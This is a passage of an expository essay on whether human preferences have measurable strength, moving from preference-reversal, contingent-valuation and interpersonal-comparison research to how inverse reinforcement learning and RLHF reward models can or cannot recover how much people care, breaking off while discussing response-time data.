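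Someone who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on the other can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a student prefers the safer of two bets, but values the riskier one at 6 dollars and the safer one at 4. A dealer who owns both can sell her the riskier bet for 6 dollars, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 4. The dealer now has both bets again, the student is 2 dollars poorer, and they can repeat the trades.

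The effect persisted with real stakes. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Six always reversed when they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did. The researchers then tried to talk these eleven out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a dealer could exploit them, and two refused to change, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

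Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. On their account, someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward for everything else. If she adjusts too little, she overprices bets with large prizes. Someone choosing between two bets has no natural starting point.

### Could there be a stable value behind the answers?

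One reply is that people have stable values and report them badly, just as a person can have a stable weight while their bathroom scale gives a slightly different reading each morning.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the simplest version of this reply, in which each student really does value one bet more and random slips explain every contradiction. Slips in choosing and slips in pricing may be common or rare, but they are equally likely whichever bet the student prefers. In the first experiment, students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. If *p* is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295 to produce these results. But this product can't exceed 0.25, so random slips alone can't explain the results.

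The reply can still be right if the errors are systematic. A scale that always adds two kilograms gives the wrong reading, but the person standing on it still has a weight. If prices depend too much on the size of the prize, perhaps we should ignore them and trust the choices. The students who changed their answers after a little persuasion seemed to be correcting a mistake.

Choices also seem to have a bias. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the riskier one carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when the safer one did. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. Choices and prices therefore respond to different features of a bet, and we have no more accurate method to check them against. The experiments don't prove that the students lacked a stable value, but they do show that an observer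 could correctly predict both a student's choice and her prices and still not know which bet mattered more to her.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Answers can also fail to change when the thing being valued becomes much larger. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage using *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. It hired a research group to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds, numbers based on how many birds real spills had killed.

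*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reports average answers of 80, 78 and 88 dollars, and a median of 25 dollars in every group. Dividing the averages by the number of birds gives a willingness to pay of 4 cents per bird in the smallest group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. An observer could therefore use the survey to support trade-off rates that differ by a factor of about 90.

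The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that people answering such surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Saving 2,000 birds provides about as much of this satisfaction as saving 200,000, so the number of birds hardly affects how much people offer to pay.

Carson blames the survey instead. Shoppers in Atlanta malls filled in the questionnaires themselves, and a few very large answers distorted the averages. The survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between them. When Carson analysed the data without the most extreme answers, the amounts did rise with the percentage saved. But his equation gives about $64 for saving 2% of the birds and about $47 for saving almost none, still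 a small increase for a hundred times as many birds. He concedes that the bird study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

Carson mainly argues that the bird study is unusual. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good. In one set of data, people would pay an average of about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57 in the region. There are also reasonable explanations for some cases in which people don't offer more. For example, if a survey asks about buying a habitat to save two species, people who know that five live there may reasonably assume they are paying to save all five.

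These studies refute the claim that people always ignore quantity, but the test is easy to pass because, as Carson says, it doesn't specify how much more people should pay for a larger quantity. The single wilderness area contained about a tenth of the total acreage, yet people would pay more than a third as much for it as for all 57 areas. This may reflect how much they care about it, since the first area someone protects may well matter more to her than the fiftieth. Or people may have known only that more is better and guessed at the rest.

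Results can be inconsistent even within one study. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that when separate groups valued different sets of species, they offered more for the larger set, but people who valued both sets did not. This is surprising, because someone who answers both questions can easily make the second answer fit the first. We can safely predict that most people would want to save the birds, but we have much less reason to trust any figure for what each bird is worth to them.

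### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even someone who makes no mistakes may not have an exact trade-off rate. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). In one of her examples, a person judges that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better than the other, but she would prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea to the original. If the coffee and the original tea were exactly equal, the more fragrant tea would also be better than the coffee. But she can reasonably judge that it isn't, so the coffee and the original tea were not equal.

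Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither seems better and they don't seem equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A very bad artist is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. We can imagine a series of artists, each slightly more creative than the last, that starts with the bad artist and ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small improvement can't turn an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. She calls their relation *parity*, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers explain such cases differently. Some think it is vague which option is better, and others think one is better but we can't tell which.

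Suppose the tenant is choosing between her present flat, which is near her sister, and a larger one across town, and she thinks neither is better. A discount of 20 dollars a month on her present rent doesn't change her mind, but 500 dollars a month would make her stay. If Chang is right, neither flat is better for her within some range of discounts, and living near her sister has no exact price. A landlord who kept halving the range of possible discounts would still arrive at a single figure, because she has to say yes or no each time, but some of its precision would come from his method. At most, someone could correctly predict the range of discounts within which neither flat is better for her.

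### What makes one desire stronger than another?

The examples of bets, birds and flats all raise the question of what we are trying to measure. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker argues that a desire's power to move a person to act is only part of its strength. Someone who is tired may feel a strong pull to keep checking his email, although it brings him no satisfaction. When he asks what he most wants to do, he is asking how much weight each desire should have in his decision, and the desire to check his email may deserve very little.

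The difference between craving something and valuing it on reflection matters if we define magnitude as what a person would give up. Suppose the tenant will pay 15 dollars for cigarettes tonight but has also paid 200 dollars for a course to help her quit. The 15 dollars measures how strongly she craves cigarettes, and the 200 dollars measures how much weight she gives to quitting when she thinks it over. A shopkeeper should predict her craving, while a friend should predict how much quitting matters to her on reflection.

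Feelings don't settle how much something matters either. Baker describes a woman who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. She also goes out in the rain to get another cup of coffee, though it would give her only slight pleasure. Baker has no clear intuition about whether she wants the clean office or the coffee more. Motivation and feeling both seem to count, but there is no common scale for adding them up.

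Feelings are also hard to compare with one another. Baker points out that it is odd to say someone is exactly as proud of running a marathon as she is pleased at the chance to watch television. We can still recognize large differences. The pride of finishing a first marathon, for example, is stronger than the mild pleasure of a mediocre sitcom. But when two different feelings are close in intensity, Baker thinks there is often no fact about which is stronger.

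Baker proposes that a person can partly settle the question by answering it. He compares her to a judge who must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to skateboards. If the law doesn't already determine the answer, the judge's ruling helps to determine it, because police and other courts will follow the ruling. In the same way, someone who concludes that she wants children more than a career abroad will start to plan accordingly and resist temptations to do otherwise. Being disposed to do these things is part of wanting children more. She may feel that she has discovered something about herself, just as the judge may think he is only reporting the law.

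She can still be wrong. Baker says that such a judgement fails if it doesn't change what she is disposed to do, and that some indeterminacy usually remains afterwards. An awkward consequence is that a person who knows that no fact yet exists has no good evidence for believing that she wants one thing more. Baker accepts that she may have to believe it irrationally.

If he is right, asking the tenant how much she wants something may change the answer. Someone trying to predict the answer beforehand can sometimes only predict what she will decide, because her existing desires don't yet favour either option.

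### Two flats and one workman

Now suppose there is a definite fact about how much each repair matters to each tenant. The landlord still has one workman this week, and must choose between the leak upstairs and the broken intercom downstairs. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation could show the landlord which tenant would get more satisfaction from a repair. Each tenant can compare their own satisfactions by introspection, but neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but thought they assume that people have similar capacities for satisfaction. That assumption, in his view, may be a good ethical principle but is not a scientific finding.

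In a later article, Robbins retold a story about a high-caste Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but didn't think he could prove him wrong in the way one can settle a question of fact.

The mathematics of choice supports him. As we saw, rescaling a tenant's numbers leaves her choices unchanged, and this includes her choices between gambles. If a repair this week, next month or never is worth 12, 4 or 0 points to her, she prefers an even chance of the best and worst, worth 6 on average, to a certain repair next month. Multiply by 10 and add 3, and she still does, by 63 to 43. The same holds for any gamble. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and value *u*ᵢ, then for any positive *a* and any *c*,

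$$\sum_i p_i\,(a\,u_i + c) = a\sum_i p_i\,u_i + c$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The average value of every option changes in the same way, so their order stays the same.

Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, explains that if people's choices alone determine how much they want things, there is no fact about which of two people wants something more. Suppose one set of numbers fits all of Ann's choices and another fits all of Bob's, and Ann's number for a walk is higher. We can make Bob's higher by adding a large enough constant to all of his numbers, and they will still fit everything he does. In that case, a system could predict every choice that both tenants will ever make and still have no way to be right or wrong about whose repair matters more.

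### Imagining both lives

The economist John Harsanyi thought a landlord could compare the tenants by imagining himself in each one's place, with that tenant's broken fixture, tastes, upbringing and income. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he defended such comparisons as judgements of fact. People's tastes have causes, so if we knew enough psychology, we could explain why the same leak distresses one person more than another. Everyone who knew the facts would then make the same comparison. And if two people are alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels ten times as much. We rely on the same principle when we assume that other people have feelings at all. The Brahmin violates this principle because he gives no evidence for the difference he asserts.

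The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Simulation and Interpersonal Utility* (1995), based a similar defence on how people understand one another. The landlord can use his own mind as a model. He imagines having the upstairs tenant's desires and living with her leak, notices how he reacts, and does the same for the man downstairs. Both reactions occur in his own mind, so he can compare them. He can learn something from this method without proving that it works, as long as it is reliable. It may be reliable, since human minds have a good deal in common.

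Daniel Hausman objects in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that utility in modern economics measures how far a person's preferences are satisfied, which is not a feeling. The upstairs tenant's wish for a dry cupboard is satisfied when the leak stops, even if she is abroad and never hears about it. A landlord who simulates both tenants can compare the feelings he imagines, but these needn't match how well each tenant's preferences are satisfied.

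Imagining an exchange of places raises a similar difficulty. If the landlord keeps any of his own tastes, he learns which life *he* would prefer. If he gives them all up, he has first the upstairs tenant's ranking and then the downstairs tenant's, and still needs a standard for comparing them. Harsanyi would look for this standard in the psychological laws that explain both rankings. But a law that only predicts each person's choices can't supply it, because the predictions would be the same whatever scale we used for the strength of each person's preferences.

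Hausman thinks that preferences alone allow only one natural comparison between people. We would assign 1 to each person's best possible outcome and 0 to their worst, then compare how far up their own scales they are. He thinks the results are unacceptable as measures of how well people's lives are going, and takes this as a reason to doubt that a good life consists in getting what one prefers. The landlord could use this rule, but it would treat the distance between the best and worst outcomes as equally important for both tenants, even if one suffers greatly and the other is content.

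Harsanyi and Goldman's view also faces a practical problem, because people's predictions didn't improve when Eyal and colleagues told them to imagine being someone else. This shows that imagination is a poor way to compare how much things matter to different people, not that there is nothing to compare. On Harsanyi and Goldman's view, a system that predicted how much each repair matters could be right about whose matters more, but it would need good evidence about how each tenant reacts.

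### Comparing how good or bad things feel

Williams accepts that choices can't settle the comparison but argues that feelings can. He imagines Ann, who hates walking and hates running slightly less. Over a week her mood darkens until she hates nearly everything else about as much. Another woman, Ann*, loves walking and loves running even more, and her mood brightens until she loves nearly everything. By Friday, the two women rank their options in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Both would rather run than watch television, though Ann finds both activities horrible and Ann* finds both delightful. Hausman's 0-to-1 rule would give running the same value for each woman, which Williams thinks is clearly wrong.

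Ann and Ann* remember different weeks and would describe them differently, so in principle we could tell them apart by what they say. Williams therefore adds Bob and Bob*, who have always felt as Ann and Ann* feel on Friday. He argues that Bob and Bob* could make the same choices throughout their lives, although Bob* wants to go running much more than Bob does.

To explain the difference, Williams starts from the idea that a person's real beliefs and desires are the ones that make the most rational sense of what he does, given his evidence. He adds that an interpretation must also make sense of the person's pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He also proposes a rule of rationality: if believing that something is so feels good or bad to a person to a certain degree, he should want that thing for its own sake, or want to avoid it, to the same degree. We could attribute to Bob* the same weak desires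 as Bob and still explain all his choices, but his delight at the prospect of a run would then be irrational. Attributing stronger desires to him makes sense of both his choices and his feelings, so it is the better interpretation.

Williams's rule doesn't require people to want whatever they enjoy. If a man takes pleasure in other people's suffering, his feelings don't match what he ought to want, and he should change his feelings.

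The account depends on a scale of feeling that everyone shares. Williams assumes that there is always a fact about how close one person's feeling is to another's, and compares this to assuming that we all see the same range of colours. Robbins could ask how we know there is always such a fact. Williams has shown how comparable feelings would make desires comparable, but not that feelings are comparable. Harsanyi's argument against assuming hidden differences without reason could help, because people whose feelings differ greatly usually show it in other ways.

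Even if the scale exists, feelings can be a misleading guide to how much something matters to someone. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but feels far more anger when someone pushes in front of her in a queue. He replies that part of the difference is in how agitated she feels, which is separate from how bad the feeling is, and that any remaining mismatch is a failure of rationality. That is plausible, but it means that an observer who knew only her feelings would get her priorities badly wrong.

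Williams's rule also treats feelings as having definite strengths. If Baker is right that different kinds of feeling can't be compared precisely, comparisons between people will be rough too. It could be a fact that a leak that drives one tenant to despair matters more to her than a slightly annoying intercom does to her neighbour, but there might be no fact about which of two miserable tenants minds a cold flat more. A system for predicting how much things matter to people would need evidence of how those things feel to them as well as of what they choose, and we should not expect it to find exact ratios.

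### Urgency instead of strength

The landlord may not need to know whose desire is stronger. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that what we owe other people depends on how urgent their interests are, which can differ from how strongly they want something. He gives the example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon doesn't think this gives the man as strong a claim on others for help with the monument as he would have for help getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from them.

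Suppose the host can cook only one dish for everyone. One guest has a severe walnut allergy. Another has looked forward to the walnut dish for weeks and would pay 1,000 dollars to have it. On Scanlon's view, the allergy comes first, because protecting someone's life is more urgent than giving someone else a meal he loves. It would still come first if the second guest's desire for the dish were the strongest at the table and the allergic guest cared unusually little about dying. If the host simply added up strengths of desire, a strong enough desire for the walnut dish would outweigh the allergic guest's desire to avoid it.

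Scanlon considers two accounts of what makes an interest urgent. On the first, it is simply a fact that some interests are more important than others. On the second, urgency is a standard that people with different values can agree to use when they make claims on one another. Either account explains why a tenant can't strengthen her claim to the workman just by caring more intensely about the colour of her hallway.

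One objection is that this overrides people's own priorities. The man with the monument has thought about his life and decided that food matters less, yet we tell him that his hunger counts for more. Scanlon's view is about what the man can ask of others, so he is still free to spend his own money on the monument. But the objection has some force when someone else controls the resources. If the upstairs tenant would rather have a working intercom than a dry cupboard, a landlord who insists on fixing the leak because leaks are more urgent is not helping her much.

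This view makes some predictions unnecessary. To compare the guests' claims, the host needs to know what walnuts would do to the allergic guest, which is a medical question. He doesn't need to know how strong either guest's desire is. How much something matters is still relevant when one person has to trade her own goods against each other, as when a faster repair means paying a surcharge and letting a stranger into her flat. It may also be relevant when two people's claims are equally urgent. If leaks are doing the same damage in both flats, the landlord may have to ask which tenant minds more, or toss a coin.

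## Can AI training on human choices recover how much people care?

AI systems can learn what people want from their choices, but the usual training methods recover how much people care only under strong assumptions. We can infer how much a person cares by varying the price she faces or watching how often she contradicts herself, but developers rarely do either. They often have only one choice between each pair of options, and they pool many people's choices as if one person had made them.

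### What behaviour leaves open

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes someone's actions and looks for a *reward function* that would explain them. A reward function gives a number to each step she might take, and the system assumes that she tries to collect as much reward as she can over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for this in 2000. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives 0 to everything fits anything she does, because no action could be a mistake under it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the early algorithms chose the reward function under which her behaviour most outperformed the alternatives. This rule gives a single answer, but it makes her preferences look as strong as possible, regardless of how strong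 they are.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what we could not determine about a reward function from different kinds of data, even with an unlimited amount. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, we can't tell them apart however much of it we collect.

If the tenant always takes the best action available, her behaviour shows which actions are best in each situation and little else. When she books a plumber every time the sink leaks, for example, we can't tell whether booking is worth 1 point more to her than waiting or 1,000, unless she happens to face prices that put bounds on the difference. The same is true if she compares pairs of outcomes and never makes a mistake. If her mistakes follow the logit rule exactly, her comparisons also reveal how large the differences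 are, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the mistakes.

Some ambiguities are harmless. Suppose the tenant gets 10 points when the plumber repairs the sink and nothing for phoning him. We could instead give her 15 points for phoning, then −5 if he makes the repair and −15 if he doesn't. Ignoring any discount for delay, she would act the same way under both reward functions, because phoning and getting the repair still adds up to 10, and phoning in vain to 0. The repair now has a negative number, but it is still 10 points better than no repair. Researchers call such a change *potential shaping*:

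$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in *s′*, *γ* is the discount for delay, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. In the example, Φ is 15 while she waits for the plumber and 0 otherwise. The change affects neither direction nor magnitude, as long as we compare whole courses of events rather than individual rewards.

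Another ambiguity is more serious because it can affect both knowing that something matters to someone and knowing how much. Suppose the plumber turns up nine times out of ten, and the tenant's choices show that a booking is worth 9 points to her on average. That average fits a reward function in which a repair is worth 10 points and a missed appointment 0, but it also fits one in which a repair is worth 0 and a missed appointment 90. Both reward functions predict the same bookings until the landlord switches to a plumber who turns up only half the time. A booking is then worth 5 points under the first and 45 under the second.

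Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in another where actions have different chances of success. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Data from several environments can reduce the problem. If we also knew that a booking with the second plumber was worth 5 points to the tenant, we could work out that she wants the repair and that it is worth 10.

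### When we don't know how rational someone is

So far we have assumed that we know how the tenant gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if we don't. They represent a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A system observes only the behaviour and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

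Any reward function can be paired with a planner that would turn it into exactly what the tenant does. She would phone the plumber if she wanted the leak fixed and was good at getting what she wants, but also if she wanted the leak to continue and was perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can't rule out the second explanation just by preferring simple ones, even though we would normally reject it as far-fetched. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and planner together. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner turns the sensible explanation into the perverse one, so the two are about equally simple.

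Other bad explanations may be simpler than the sensible one. One is that the tenant wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that whatever she does is worth 1 point to her and everything else 0, so phoning an ambulance is worth as much to her as switching on a light. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a strict proof, that any explanation people would accept is longer than these because it has to include detailed facts about human biases.

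Their result therefore applies to the direction of a preference as well as its strength, and watching the tenant in more situations won't necessarily help. They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone.

A follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, discusses the obvious objection that we could find out what someone wants by observing more of their behaviour. If Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, she may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. We could tell which from how she responds when he flirts with her, or from what she tells her friends. The post replies that we can do this only because we already assume that Alice is like other people. Since people make similar assumptions about one another, a system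 could learn and use them, so the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". One commenter objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify from behaviour than the preferences themselves. The author agreed, but hoped to identify both by studying how people's minds work as well as what they do.

Assumptions borrowed from people will probably help an AI more with what someone wants than with how strongly they want it, because people are better at judging the first. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the tenant secretly likes leaks. It is much harder to say how far a bias has distorted the price she would pay. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. To work out what a box of chocolates was worth to a participant, we would need to know how far the digits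 had moved their price, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People read a prompt and two possible responses, and pick the better one. The developers train a *reward model* to give each response a score that predicts these picks, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. For each pick, the reward model's error, or loss, is

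$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\big)$$

where *r* is the score. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen responses and lowering those of rejected ones. If people pick A over B in a share *p* of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is the logit rule in reverse, with *b* set to 1.

We can read the differences between scores as magnitudes only if people's mistakes follow the logit rule, people are equally careful about every pair, and all the picks reflect the same values. There must also be enough picks, on the same pair or on similar ones, to show how often people would choose each response.

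These conditions often fail. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one judgement of each pair. Even with many judgements, the reward model will treat correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice as about equally important, because nearly everyone would prefer the better response in both cases.

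If everyone picks the same option, moving its score further above the others always lowers the loss. Developers can stop the scores from growing forever by penalizing large ones, but the gap between scores then depends on the size of the penalty, not on how much anyone cares.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often reduce rankings to pairs of chosen and rejected responses and ignore how far apart the two were.

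### Nineteen diners and one allergic guest

Pooling different people's choices makes the problem worse. Suppose a caterer asks twenty diners whether they want walnuts in a dish. Nineteen would gain 1 point each from walnuts. The other is allergic and would lose 500. We assume that a point means the same for everyone, which is controversial, and that each diner picks what is better for them.

Walnuts win 95 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on these choices will score the dish with walnuts higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. But adding walnuts would lower the diners' total by 481 points (19 − 500 = −481). If the allergic guest would lose only 2 points instead of 500, the choices and the score would be the same, but adding walnuts would raise the total by 17 points.

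Allowing for mistakes in the diners' choices hardly helps. Suppose their choices follow the logit rule with *b* = 1. The nineteen choose walnuts 73 percent of the time, and the allergic guest practically never does. Walnuts win 69 percent of all comparisons and score 0.821 higher. If the guest would lose 5 points instead of 500, walnuts would score 0.823 higher. She avoids walnuts so reliably in both cases that her choices give almost no information about which loss she faces.

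The caterer could label each choice with who made it. The reward model could then learn that this guest should not get walnuts, which would be enough if everyone had their own plate. But if they all share one dish, the caterer still needs to know how her loss compares with the others' gains.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean any information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing, what mood they are in or which instructions they have received. They prove that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a standard reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the other options.

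They also show that this count depends on where an option comes in each person's ranking. The allergic guest can only put the walnut dish last, and she would do the same if she merely disliked walnuts. Options that matter enormously to a few people therefore tend to get too little weight.

This can produce the wrong result even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose twenty diners value three dishes as follows.

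| Dish | Value to each of 12 diners | Value to each of 8 diners | Total value | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walnut dish | 10 | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| Soup | 1 | 2 | 28 | 70% |
| Salad | 0 | 1 | 8 | 20% |

The walnut dish has by far the highest total value, and a majority prefers it to both the soup and the salad. But the soup wins more comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to the salad, so the reward model scores the soup highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failure, in which an option that beats every other one head-to-head still loses.

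The twelve could get their walnut dish by falsely claiming to prefer the salad to the soup. The soup would then win only 40 percent of its comparisons, and the walnut dish would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people who know how developers use their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices still ranks options by their average value if people's values differ from the average in the same random way for every option. Small differences in taste might come close to this, but an allergy does not, because it makes one dish far worse for a few people and doesn't affect the other dishes. The researchers also prove that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average value.

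They tested the problem on a dataset in which some people had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They showed reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness picks scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 percent of pairs. The figure was 52.4 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness picks and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. The picks didn't show how serious a harm was compared with a loss of helpfulness, so the combined model had no good way to weigh one against the other.

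Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, then judge it by a score near the bottom of its range. The best version reduced the figure from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. A caterer could use the same method to notice that people disagree about walnuts and leave them out to be safe. But he still couldn't learn whether the guest would lose 5 points or 500, because her choices are the same in both cases.

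### How much value can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the results can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the best average value that anyone could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could end up with a fifth of what was possible. They place every value between 0 and 1 and assume that each person's choices follow the logit rule, with *b* the same for everyone. They write *b* as *β*. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

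$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many people take part. When *β* is 10, for example, someone chooses an option worth 0.1 more to them 73 percent of the time, and the limit is about 5.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose one of 21 diners would gain 1 point from a special dish and nothing from any other. The other twenty would each gain 0.01 points from any ordinary dish and nothing from the special one. The first diner almost always chooses the special dish, while the others choose an ordinary dish over it about 52.5 percent of the time. Together, they choose the special dish in almost exactly half of all comparisons. Comparisons between ordinary dishes also split evenly, so nothing in the data identifies the special dish, even though it is worth 1 point in total and each ordinary dish is worth only 0.2.

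When *β* is large, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about *β*, which is twice this limit. The distortion can be far higher in realistic conditions, because developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Suppose the original model hardly ever produces the response that most people like best. The developers then have to choose between two other responses, and the reward model may have ranked these badly because people mostly compared them with the popular one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. In their example, the error favours a tiny minority over a large majority, so pooling doesn't always favour the majority.

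They find that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the lowest distortion possible. It looks for a chatbot whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any rival equally close to the original model. This improves the worst case, but it wouldn't save the allergic guest, because walnuts still win most comparisons. If we divide the diners' points by 500 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, *β* becomes 500 and the guarantee allows a distortion of 250. Leaving out the walnuts is worth about 26 times as much as serving them, so serving them is still within the guarantee.

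### Asking for amounts

If comparisons contain too little information, the simplest way to get more is to let people say whether one response is slightly better or much better. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that the steps on such a scale don't stand for definite amounts. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, the nineteen diners who slightly prefer walnuts add 19 and the allergic guest subtracts 3, so the total still favors walnuts.

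Whitfill and Slocum propose asking what people would pay for the better response. They first prove that comparisons aren't enough even when all the values belong to one person. Suppose two chatbots are identical except that one gives better medical advice and the other writes better birthday messages. Two developers agree on which response is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the messages. They would make the same comparisons but want different chatbots, so any training method that uses only comparisons must choose the wrong chatbot for one of them.

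Asking people for amounts solves this problem in theory. If we fit scores to the amounts by minimizing the squared error, each difference in score becomes the average amount people gave. If the diners reported their true values in points, the average for walnuts would be (19 × 1 − 500)/20, or about −24, and the caterer would leave them out. But this result depends on one person in twenty. If 5 percent of a large crowd were allergic and the caterer asked ten people, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of the ten was allergic. Someone who answered −500 as a joke could also make the caterer leave out walnuts for everyone.

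To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts from five people for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Giving an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking a response. They then compared training a chatbot with *direct preference optimization*, which learns from picks without a separate reward model, and with a version of it that learns from amounts.

In the first experiment, people compared two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which one they preferred overall. Training on amounts identified the preferred chatbot in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on picks. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent. This is the most direct evidence that amounts help, because it tests the trade-offs against people's overall judgement.

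In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the "true" values. Training on exact differences in value achieved an average value 50 percent higher than training on picks. This is the gain when the amounts are exactly right, but amounts from real people contain errors.

The third experiment used the amounts people had actually given.

| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on amounts |
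| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts made the chatbot better where people cared more and worse on style, but it didn't make the chatbot right more often overall. The improvements are modest, but we would expect them if the amounts contained information about how much people care.

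The amounts were also hypothetical. To make different people's answers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by how much they typically vary. This would remove the effect of differences in wealth, but it could also remove differences in how much people care. If every question on the caterer's form involved a food that could kill one guest, the division would shrink her large answers to the same size as everyone else's. Whitfill and Slocum were trying to learn one developer's preferences, so they didn't have to settle whose answers should count for more.

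### Response times as training data

Developers can also record how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt the person choosing. In the drift diffusion model, the two equations we saw earlier combine into a simple one:

$$\frac{P(A) - P(B)}{\text{average time}} = \frac{\mu}{\theta}$$

The right-hand side is proportional to how much more the person values A, as long as her carefulness θ stays the same. As the preference gets stronger, choice frequencies level off near 100 percent, but this ratio keeps growing.

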